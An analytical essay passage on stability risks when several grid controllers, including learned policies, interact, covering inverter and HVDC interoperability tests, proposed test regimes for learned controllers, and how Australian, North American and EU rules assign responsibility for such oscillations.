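Simpler simulations leave out fast changes in the network and generally overestimate damping. Chaudhuri found that the overestimate is larger on weak grids and with fast phase-locked loops, the software that keeps an inverter synchronized with the grid. A plant can therefore look stable in a simpler simulation but oscillate in a detailed one.

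With a sealed model, an operator can see that a plant oscillates but not which setting causes it. Chaudhuri partly addresses this by estimating each plant's behaviour from outside, combining the estimates with a known model of the network, and calculating how much each plant contributes to the oscillation. This can identify the plant responsible, but only its maker can then find the setting.

The model can also be wrong. ESIG lists keeping the model consistent with the software running in the field among the main difficulties, along with complex secrecy agreements between makers, line owners and operators. Even detailed models from the makers may not reproduce what happened, as the failed reconstructions of the 2017 Texas events showed.

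The number of cases also limits testing. If each of N controllers has M possible settings, there are Mᴺ combinations. Ten controllers that can each be disconnected or in one of four settings have 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Testing each combination on 32 grid layouts would take 312.5 million simulations. At ten minutes per simulation, one computer would need about 5,900 years to run them all.

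Software testers face the same problem and often settle for testing every pair of settings. A few dozen well-chosen simulations are enough to cover every combination of settings for any two controllers. Most runs can include all ten controllers, which matters because three controllers can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. The simulations could still miss a fault that requires three particular settings at once.

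### Bench tests of inverters

Tests on real equipment avoid errors in the device model. *Mapping and Evolving Interoperability Testing in European Energy Systems* (2025) distinguishes conformance tests, which check one device against a standard, from interoperability tests, which check whether several devices work together. Australian researchers have shown how much the results can differ.

CSIRO's *Topic 9* (2024), an interim report for Australia's national science agency, describes tests of 21 pairs of inverters. These were mostly small conventional units for solar panels and batteries, and all complied with the Australian standard. The researchers connected each pair to the same point and applied the disturbances they had used on single units. When the timing of the voltage wave suddenly jumped, the inverters in 15 pairs behaved differently than they had alone. The same happened in 11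 pairs during voltage dips and in eight during voltage rises. The table gives some examples.

| Inverters | Disturbance | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 and 49 | Jump of 45 degrees | 48 stayed on, 49 cut its power | Both disconnected |
| 48, 49 and 52 | Jump of 45 degrees | 48 and 52 stayed on, 49 cut its power | All three disconnected |
| 47 and 48 | Voltage 17.5% high for 220 milliseconds | 47 cut its power | Both stayed on |

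Testing inverters together did not always make them behave worse. CSIRO's detailed list for 14 pairs contains 43 cases in which an inverter behaved differently in a pair than alone. In 32 of them the inverter moved towards cutting its power or disconnecting, and in 11 it moved the other way. Inverter 48 accounts for 17 of the 32, so the pattern depends heavily on one model. The list also gives two different results for inverter 54 when tested alone in what appears to be the same voltage dip, so some of the differences may come from variation between repeated tests or from errors in the list.

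In their final report in *Topic 9*, Ahmad, Konstantinou and colleagues (2025) conclude that inverters from different makers consistently did worse together than alone. Three inverters from one maker did better together, staying on through disturbances that had disconnected them when alone. This complicates the case for using many vendors, because different designs are less likely to share a fault but may disturb one another more.

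Ahmad and colleagues then weakened the grid by adding inductance between it and the inverter. A small increase, such as from 3 to 4 millihenries, could make an inverter disconnect. Several models performed better at half power than at full power, but the 17-hertz oscillation at West Murray occurred only in weak sunlight, so testing at only one of these levels could miss a problem. One inverter stayed connected when the voltage was 20% high for 80 milliseconds but disconnected when the rise lasted 220 milliseconds.

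These results concern disconnection and reduced output more than growing oscillations, and they cover a small part of the market. A country with 50 inverter models in use would have 1,225 possible pairs of models and 19,600 possible sets of three.

### High-voltage links from several makers

Converter stations for high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links are far fewer and more expensive, so their makers and buyers can afford to test particular combinations. *Assessment of interoperability in multi-vendor VSC-HVDC systems* (Despouys, Rault and colleagues, 2018) describes the first systematic attempt. Three makers supplied detailed models built to a common specification, and the researchers simulated more than 1,000 realistic scenarios on five network designs. About 15% revealed real problems between the makers' systems, so the common specification had not ensured that they would work together.

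A larger European project, InterOPERA, runs from January 2023 to April 2027. CORDIS's *Enabling interoperability of multi-vendor HVDC grids*, the project's report to mid-2024, lists four HVDC makers, two wind turbine makers, three wind farm developers and eight system operators. It states that HVDC systems from different makers do not yet work together. EMTP's *InterOPERA Enabling Interoperability of Multi‑Terminal Multi‑Vendor HVDC Grids* describes the project's demonstrator, which has three 2-gigawatt converter stations, wind farms, switching stations and a controller for the whole direct-current grid.

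*Testing models and physical CP replicas prior to interaction studies* (Bonnet, Bakhshi-Jafarabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two laboratories combined sealed control code from seven makers in two simulation programs without numerical conflicts. This made interaction tests possible but does not show that the converters are stable together. The laboratories also received physical copies of the control equipment, called replicas, and connected them to a simulated grid running in real time. Tests worked with one maker's replicas at a time, but limits on the simulation's time step were delaying tests with several makers' replicas.

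InterOPERA has also produced a standard process for such studies. According to CORDIS, the process sets out when to use ordinary simulation, real control code and real hardware, and which signals and parameters each maker must supply. The later stages can also include scanning. *Virtual control and protection system in real time software in the loop* (2026) measures impedance with the control system running both as software and on hardware.

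### Tests for learned controllers

Scanning and sealed-model simulation also work for a fixed learned policy, but the scan frequencies have to suit the controller. A policy that acts every five minutes cannot track oscillations with periods shorter than ten minutes, so its scan might cover periods from ten minutes to a day. The scan also needs to be run at more closely spaced operating points, because a neural network's gain can change abruptly between similar conditions.

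The table separates what researchers and engineers have tried from what is still a proposal.

| Test | Tried so far | Proposed for learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play matrix | Cooperative games | Policies from separate developers on one detailed grid model |
| Search for the worst disturbance | Models of conventional inverters, and learned controllers from one team | A joint search across several developers' sealed policies |
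| Retesting after an update | Conventional plants, such as those at West Murray | Automatic retests with every neighbour before each release |
| Shared test environment | HVDC controls | A permanent laboratory that holds every developer's current policy |

A *cross-play matrix* would show how each policy performs with every other. Suppose three developers each train a policy for two batteries on one line, with a copy of the policy controlling each battery. In developer A's training, the copy nearer the substation learns to correct 150% of a voltage error per step and the farther one 30%. B's policy learns the reverse, and C's corrects 90% in both positions. Each entry in the matrix is the total gain for one pairing, which must stay below 2.

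| Nearer battery | Farther battery: A | Farther battery: B | Farther battery: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.8 | **3.0** | **2.4** |
| **B** | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| **C** | 1.2 | **2.4** | 1.8 |

Every policy is stable alone and when paired with a copy of itself, so each developer would find nothing wrong in its own tests. Three of the six mixed pairs are unstable. Order also matters, since A and B are unstable when A is nearer the substation but stable when B is.

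In a real test, the testers would run each cell under many grid conditions and record the damping ratio of the least-damped oscillation and the largest voltage deviation. Ten policies would need 100 cells, and the testers should add runs with three or more policies together. They should also include several training runs from each developer, to separate differences between developers from differences due to the random start.

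A *search for the worst joint disturbance* would replace a fixed list of test cases. A program varies the size and timing of faults, the weather and each battery's charge, runs the simulation, and keeps adjusting these conditions to make the swings larger. In the earlier example of three controllers with a deadband, a 5-volt disturbance dies out and a 10-volt one grows. Trying 7.5, then 6.25, then about 5.6 volts would narrow the threshold to between 5.6 and 6.25 volts. With dozens of quantities to vary, a search could miss the worst case, so finding no instability would not prove the system safe.

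Random tests offer a weaker but clearer assurance. If 300 simulations drawn at random from realistic conditions produce no failures, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. But if a grid meets such conditions every hour, a rate just under 1% would still mean more than 80 failures a year.

*Retesting* takes fewer runs than the first test. When one of ten policies changes, the testers need to rerun only its row and column of the matrix, which is 19 cells instead of 100. They should also repeat every disturbance that has caused a failure. The plant would then have to run exactly the version they tested. A policy that keeps learning in service cannot meet that condition, so its developer would have to freeze it between tests or keep its changes within limits that the tests cover.

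A *shared test environment* would let rival developers test together without showing one another their code. Each would submit a sealed policy, and a laboratory would return the results and waveforms. The nearest existing example is Britain's National HVDC Centre, which, according to Vogel, aims to host a replica of every HVDC control system on its network and has planned for 28. Developers might tune their policies to a known set of tests, so the laboratory should keep some scenarios secret and change them regularly.

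### Connecting in stages

No laboratory model includes everything on the real grid, so operators commonly raise a new plant's output in steps. A plant might pause at 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of its capacity. At each step, engineers make a small change, such as switching a capacitor, and compare the plant's response with the simulated one. If the two differ, the plant stays at that level until the developer explains why.

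Engineers should also connect the inverters in steps, since even an inverter delivering no power can contribute to an oscillation. The tests should cover low output with every inverter connected and, for a battery run by a learned policy, different charge levels and price patterns. Neighbouring plants should not change their software during the tests, or the engineers will not know which change caused a new oscillation.

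After connection, monitoring has to be fast enough to detect oscillations. Readings taken once a second would miss a steady 17-hertz oscillation, because exactly 17 cycles pass between readings. At 30 readings a second, it would look like a 13-hertz oscillation. Measuring its frequency correctly requires more than 34 readings a second.

Monitoring can also give a warning before an oscillation starts to grow. After each small disturbance, a program can compare the heights of successive swings. If they fall only from 1.0 to 0.9 volts, the damping ratio is about ln(1/0.9)/2π ≈ 0.017. A steady decline in that ratio over several weeks would be a reason to check recent software updates and new connections. Chaudhuri lists near-real-time detection as one of four layers of defence against oscillations, with better control design, stricter connection tests and analysis after events, and describes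 this as ongoing research.

### Finding the source and disconnecting it

Once an oscillation has started, measuring the energy flow at its frequency can help locate the source, because a plant with negative resistance supplies energy at that frequency. If one farm supplies 50 kilowatts at the oscillation frequency, two others absorb 20 and 10, and the wires absorb the other 20, the first farm is the most likely source. Das and colleagues note that the accuracy of the measurements limits this method. A farm identified this way may also be stable without its neighbours, as the third solar farm at West Murray was.

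A second check would be to briefly lower each controller's gain, one at a time, and see whether the damping improves. This is still a proposal for learned controllers. It requires each policy to have a setting that scales its response, which developers could build in from the start.

The operator may have to act before anyone has found the source. At 17 hertz with a damping ratio of −0.01, an oscillation doubles in amplitude in about two-thirds of a second, so the response has to be automatic. ESIG lists relays that detect subsynchronous currents and schemes that automatically disconnect plants in defined conditions. When batteries and traders swing over several minutes, an operator has time to decide what to do, but it can intervene only if it already has the authority to override their controllers.

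The operator and the plant owners should therefore agree in advance how large and how long an oscillation must be to trigger action, and in what order plants respond. Plants could first switch to a gentler fallback mode and then, if the swings continue, disconnect one by one, since losing them all at once would be another large disturbance. The agreement should also cover what evidence an owner needs before reconnecting a plant, because an oscillation can return, as it did in Texas in August 2017.

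## Who is responsible when no single controller is at fault

Owners can agree in advance who disconnects first during an oscillation, but that does not settle who pays for the damage. Suppose three plants share a line that is stable as long as their total gain stays below 2. Plant A connected first with a gain of 0.9, then B with 0.7 and C with 0.5. The total is 2.1, so after a disturbance each voltage error is 10% larger than the last and has the opposite sign. The swings cause €210,000 of damage before the plants disconnect.

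Every owner met the connection requirements, which covered only whether each plant was stable by itself. The damage required all three plants, since no two had a total gain above 1.6. Yet any one owner could have prevented it by lowering its plant's gain by slightly more than 0.1.

Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Here, it would not have happened without each owner's conduct, so each owner counts as a cause of all the damage. With four plants of gain 0.7, the total is 2.8. Removing any one plant leaves 2.1, which is still enough to make the line oscillate, so no owner counts as a cause under the same test.

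The choice of rule also affects what owners do beforehand. Suppose that lowering one plant's gain by 0.2 would make the line stable, and that this costs €10,000 at B, €40,000 at C and €60,000 at A, where it means replacing old hardware. A good rule would lead to the change being made at B.

### Four ways to divide the bill

The table shows who would pay for the damage under each rule, with two versions of the proportional one.

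| Rule | A | B | C | System operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last to connect pays | 0 | 0 | €210,000 | 0 |
| Largest contributor pays | €210,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All pay in proportion to gain | €90,000 | €70,000 | €50,000 | 0 |
| All pay equally | €70,000 | €70,000 | €70,000 | 0 |
| System operator pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | €210,000 |

Charging the last to connect is simple, and C was the only owner who could have studied both of the other plants before building. C would spend €40,000 on its own controller to avoid the bill, unless it could pay B to make the cheaper change. But C may not know B's settings or costs, and B could hold out for almost €40,000. The rule also encourages developers to connect early with a high gain, because A and B lose nothing by using up 1.6 of the available 2. It is a poor way to assign responsibility if the oscillation starts years later, after A has updated its software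 or the grid has weakened.

If the largest contributor pays, A has a reason to lower its gain below B's. At 0.69, the total would be 1.89 and the line would be stable. But A's high gain also lets it correct more of each ordinary disturbance than the others do, so the rule discourages useful work. A's owner could also register the plant as two plants with gains of 0.45, which would make B the largest without any physical change. The result also depends on how investigators measure a contribution. AEMO named one West Murray solar farm as the main contributor because the 17-hertz oscillation never appeared without it, but in this example removing any one of the plants would prevent the oscillation.

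The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, gives equal shares here. It averages what each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could have arrived. The third plant to arrive always adds the whole €210,000, and each plant is third in one-third of the orders. Shares based on gain reward restraint more. Under either version, each owner would save money by making the repair if nobody else did, but would save more if someone else made it. All three might therefore wait, like the two traders in the balancing market, or all three might act and spend €110,000 when €10,000 would have been enough. Shares based on gain also require measuring the gains, and a learned policy's gain can depend on the conditions at the time.

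Only the system operator can see all three plants and knows the limit. It could compare the costs, have B make the change and divide the €10,000 among the owners. But an operator that pays for every failure has a reason to refuse connections or demand very wide margins, since others bear most of the cost of turning away a useful plant. The owners would have little reason to moderate their controllers' gains, and the operator would probably recover its costs from electricity customers.

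### Australia's move to shared system strength

Australia first made the last plant to connect responsible, but later replaced that rule. In September 2017 the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules for the national electricity market, introduced a requirement that new plants "do no harm" to system strength, with the full arrangements taking effect in July 2018. A developer had to show that its plant would not make the grid too weak for existing plants to run stably, or pay for a remedy such as a synchronous condenser. The five West Murray solar farms were approved before this rule, so there was no latecomer to charge for their instability.

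The rule protected existing plants but dealt with each new connection separately. Several developers in one area might each buy a small condenser when one large machine would have served them all for less. An assessment could also become out of date when a project ahead in the queue changed its design. Nobody had to strengthen the grid before a developer's plant created a need.

In October 2021 the commission replaced this approach. Transmission companies must now provide enough system strength for the plants that AEMO forecasts, a duty that took full effect on December 2, 2025. Since March 2023 a developer whose plant uses up system strength has been able to choose between providing its own remedy and paying a charge:

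charge = unit price × locational factor × quantity.

The locational factor reflects where on the network the plant connects. The quantity depends on the plant's size and on how weak a grid its equipment can tolerate, so a developer pays less if its inverters need less support. New plants must also meet a minimum standard for operating on a weak grid.

In the three-plant example, a stronger grid would reduce every plant's gain. If the voltage moved 10% less for each unit of output, their total would fall from 2.1 to 1.89, and the line would be stable without any change to the controllers. Under this arrangement, the network company acts first and the newcomers then repay part of the cost according to what they use, which combines two of the four rules.

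Customers pay any costs the charges do not cover, so they bear the risk that the forecast plants never connect. More system strength also does not fix every interaction. The grid was strong enough, by the usual measure, at all three solar farms in the 17-hertz oscillation. The transmission companies' duty has been in full effect for only a year, which is too short to judge whether the new system prevents problems like the one at West Murray.

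### North America's large computing loads

North American regulators first had to establish whom they could hold responsible. According to NERC (2026), its authority covers each user, owner or operator of the bulk power system, but data centres were not on its register of companies that must follow its standards. NERC acknowledged this gap in a draft alert meant to cover it while NERC wrote new rules.

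It issued the alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on May 4. The alert's seven actions are all addressed to the companies that plan, own and operate the grid.

| Subject | What the grid companies should do |
|---|---|
| Models | Collect each site's settings for protection, backup power and reconnection, how fast its demand can change, and what it computes |
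| Studies | Find areas at risk of instability, and faults that could make many sites drop out together |
| Changes | Review the site again when it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training |
| Commissioning | Check the model against the finished site, test at full load and no load, and warn the owners of nearby plants |
| Staying connected | Make sure that faults which clear normally do not cause sites to lose supply, and work with customers on their equipment |
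| Recording | Install fault recorders, or get access to the customer's, and share the data with investigators |
| Communication | Set up direct contact with sites and give them instructions that prevent emergencies |

Several of these actions are directly relevant to interaction. The studies cover the combined loss of many sites, a change of settings triggers a new review, and neighbours learn of tests in advance. A group of learned controllers would need the same duties, with retraining treated as a change of settings.

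Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for ignoring the actions it calls for. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that companies "must implement" these actions, which is inconsistent with the alert's own terms. A grid company that wants to comply can obtain a data centre's settings only through its own connection requirements or the customer's cooperation.

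Registration would place duties on the data centres. In the spring, NERC planned to register a single "Computational Load Entity" for sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts or more. In August, NERC (2026) proposed separate entries for owners and operators. *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that the thresholds rose at the same time to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. Separating the two roles should make it harder for the owner of a building and the company running it to pass responsibility to each other.

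The higher threshold could exclude some relevant sites. The data centres that left the grid in Virginia in 2024 shed only about 21 megawatts each on average. Some of them may draw much more than that, and neighbouring buildings may count as one site. Still, a per-site threshold is poorly suited to common-mode responses, where many small units can do as much harm as a few large ones.

The draft standards that NERC (2026) published for comment in August cover connection studies and modelling data, operating data and communications, and the coordination of protection equipment with disturbance monitoring. Unlike the alert, such standards become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, approves them. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), a FERC order of July 16, gave NERC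 until December 31 to file the first standards and the registration criteria, because FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. A plan for further standards is due by March 1, 2027. The law firm Steptoe, in *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, warns data centre owners of a substantial risk of FERC enforcement.

Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the first standards had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. Both were still proposals as of early December.

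PJM (2026) filed a proposal on November 16 to require computing loads of 50 megawatts or more to stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances. The requirements would take effect on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM states that compliance would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event. This is plausible because the data centres disconnected during a routine fault, but PJM is assessing its own proposal.

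In a separate matter, FERC found in October that PJM's plan to curtail large loads without matching new generation intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Even a grid operator that sees a collective problem clearly may therefore lack the authority to impose its preferred remedy.

NERC has brought newcomers under its rules before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* (2025) describes how NERC sought to apply data-sharing and protection standards to more solar, wind and battery plants. NERC's board also adopted standards on modelling such plants in October 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. In February 2026, FERC approved a set of standards on checking and sharing models, according to Texas RE, the regional body for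 Texas. NERC is moving considerably faster with data centres than it did with these plants, whose rules came many years after the first wind farm oscillations.

None of these rules depends on whether a controller is learned. A data centre comes under the proposals because of its size and its computers, even if ordinary relays control its connection. A battery with a learned policy would come under the rules for generators, which would treat its policy like any other control code. This makes sense for stability, which depends more on how a controller responds than on how it was made, but rules that rely on a fixed model are poorly suited to a policy that keeps learning.

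### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act takes the opposite approach and regulates systems because they use AI. It classifies as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

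The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure would endanger people or property. An explanatory recital describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A learned program that detects oscillations and disconnects plants would probably qualify. It is much less clear that a battery's trading policy would, even though many such policies could together endanger the grid.

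The company that places a high-risk system on the market, called the provider, must manage its risks, document it, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and test its accuracy and robustness. Three of the detailed provisions deal with other systems:

- The technical documentation must describe, where applicable, how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems.
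- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in its environment, in particular those due to interaction with people or other systems.
- Monitoring after sale must include, where relevant, an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems.

The Act therefore recognises interaction, but it makes each provider responsible for analysing its own system. In the three-plant example, A's provider would have to consider B and C, but the Act does not entitle it to their policies, models or logs, so even a careful analysis could rest on wrong assumptions about them. No provision requires anyone to test the three together, and no provider is responsible for the total of 2.1.

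Providers must also report serious incidents, and must do so within two days of becoming aware of them if they involve a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty depends on a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the provider's own system and the incident. After an interaction failure, every provider might sincerely conclude that its system had worked as designed. An hour-long oscillation that leaves no damage may also not count as irreversible.

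A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning, so a provider can retrain every month within that plan without a new assessment. But operators of neighbouring systems may have relied on the old behaviour, and the provider has no general duty to tell them about the change.

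### What the new product liability rules add

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation after harm. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, whether the maker supplies it on a device or over a network. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

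A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging defectiveness, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection. The court must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale.

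This comes closer than the AI Act to making someone responsible for interactions between controllers. A court could decide that A's maker should have expected other controllers on the line, and that a gain of 0.9 left too little room for them. But the directive does not treat the three controllers together as a product, so if the court finds that each was reasonably safe given what its maker could foresee, no maker is liable. The wording could also refer mainly to devices that people deliberately use together, so it is uncertain how courts will treat products that share only a power line.

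If two or more makers are liable for the same damage, a claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, and the makers then divide the cost among themselves under national law. This helps when nobody can separate their contributions. A maker's liability to the claimant also isn't reduced because a third party's conduct contributed to the damage. However, these provisions don't make a maker liable if the court finds no defect.

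The rules on evidence may matter more in practice. Once the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Sealed neural policies could often make proof that difficult.

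Makers remain responsible for defects caused by software updates they control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can take on a maker's liability. This might include a plant owner who retrains a policy on its own data.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for business, and loss of private data. A household whose heat pump burned out during the swings could claim for it. The directive would not cover the revenue the plants' owners lost while the plants were disconnected, or the €210,000 of damage in the example if they owned the equipment. Companies have to settle those losses through contracts, insurance or national liability law.

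### Roads and supply chains without an operator

On a grid, the operator and the network companies can usually refuse a connection, demand a model, limit a plant's output and investigate after an event. AEMO used all of these powers at West Murray. The next table shows who holds similar powers elsewhere.

| Power | Public roads | One warehouse | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a newcomer after checking it with the others | Nobody; regulators generally assess one model or fleet at a time | Site owner | Nobody |
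| Obtain models or control code | Regulators, to a limited extent | Site owner, by contract | Trading partners, by contract |
| Intervene while the system is running | Road authorities and police, mainly through signs, signals and closures | Fleet control | Each company, for its own orders |
| Collect records from everyone afterwards | Investigators after serious crashes | Site owner | Nobody |

After the power cut in San Francisco, the city's transport agency had to rely on its own staff's reports, while Waymo had the full logs. The agency's lack of logs was manageable with one main fleet. If two companies' taxis had blocked each other, each company's log would have shown only its own vehicles waiting for an obstacle to move.

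Cruise control has a similar gap. A regulator can approve a string-unstable car because a single follower remains safe, but drivers further back who have to brake hard cannot practically prove what each car ahead contributed.

In a supply chain, contracts can deal with part of the problem. A retailer can share sales data with its wholesaler, and the two can agree to limit how much orders change. But each contract usually covers only one link, while the bullwhip effect grows over several. Competition law also restricts what rival retailers may tell one another, so they can't freely pool their ordering plans.

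### Whether to create a coordinating body

The best argument for a coordinating body is that someone has to know the total gain. However careful A, B and C are, they can't find out that their gains add up to 2.1 if each knows only its own. A body with the right to see all three could also choose the cheapest repair and set a limit for the next plant before anyone builds it. The record from grids supports this, since at West Murray AEMO had the makers' models and the authority to act on their predictions.

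That record also shows that coordination can cause delays. The five solar farms ran under limits for seven months while dozens of other projects waited. A coordinating body for roads might delay a safer driving system in the same way, and people would be injured during the wait. Established companies could use the body's procedures to keep out competitors. The body could also become a single point of failure, since a wrong model or limit would affect every controller that relied on it.

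The case is also weaker outside electricity because a body with strong powers would have no validated test and would have to decide largely by guesswork. Grid engineers share a measurable quantity, a known limit and simulations good enough to predict many oscillations. Traffic planners have nothing as precise for route choice, and nobody has a reliable limit for the number of learning agents in a supply chain. Most of the evidence that learned controllers would destabilise one another in these settings comes from small simulations.

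Duties to share information would cost less and would produce the evidence that such a body would need. Three seem most useful:

- **Models.** A developer would deposit a sealed copy of its current policy with a shared test laboratory.
- **Logs.** Each owner would keep time-stamped records of measurements, actions and software versions, with clocks accurate enough to show which controller moved first. An investigator could collect them after an event.
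- **Update notices.** A developer would announce when a policy changes and how its response differs, so that neighbours know when old test results no longer apply.

There are good objections to each duty. Detailed models of a grid and its controls would help an attacker. Sharing live actions or plans could help trading programs coordinate against customers, which is why the Dutch grid operators want to publish bids only once they are final. There can also be too many notices to use. If ten neighbours each retrain monthly, each receives 108 notices a year from the other nine, and most will describe changes that don't matter.

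Limits on access would partly address this. Investigators could request logs only after an event, and developers could skip the notice if a new policy stays within a response range they have already declared. NERC's draft standards already cover modelling data, operating data and disturbance monitoring, so the grid could serve as a test of such duties before other sectors copy them. On roads, an existing regulator could begin with common log formats for driverless fleets and joint exercises for a citywide power cut.

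A duty to share information would not decide who pays for a change. If A, B and C had exchanged models, all three would have known about the instability in advance, but each might still have waited for another to act. Someone therefore needs the power to order a change and divide its cost where a shared limit is known and the harm would be severe, as on a weak part of a grid. On a motorway or in a supply chain, the limit is unknown and the harm usually builds up more slowly, so it is reasonable to require the records first and create stronger powers only if they show a problem that the companies do not fix.
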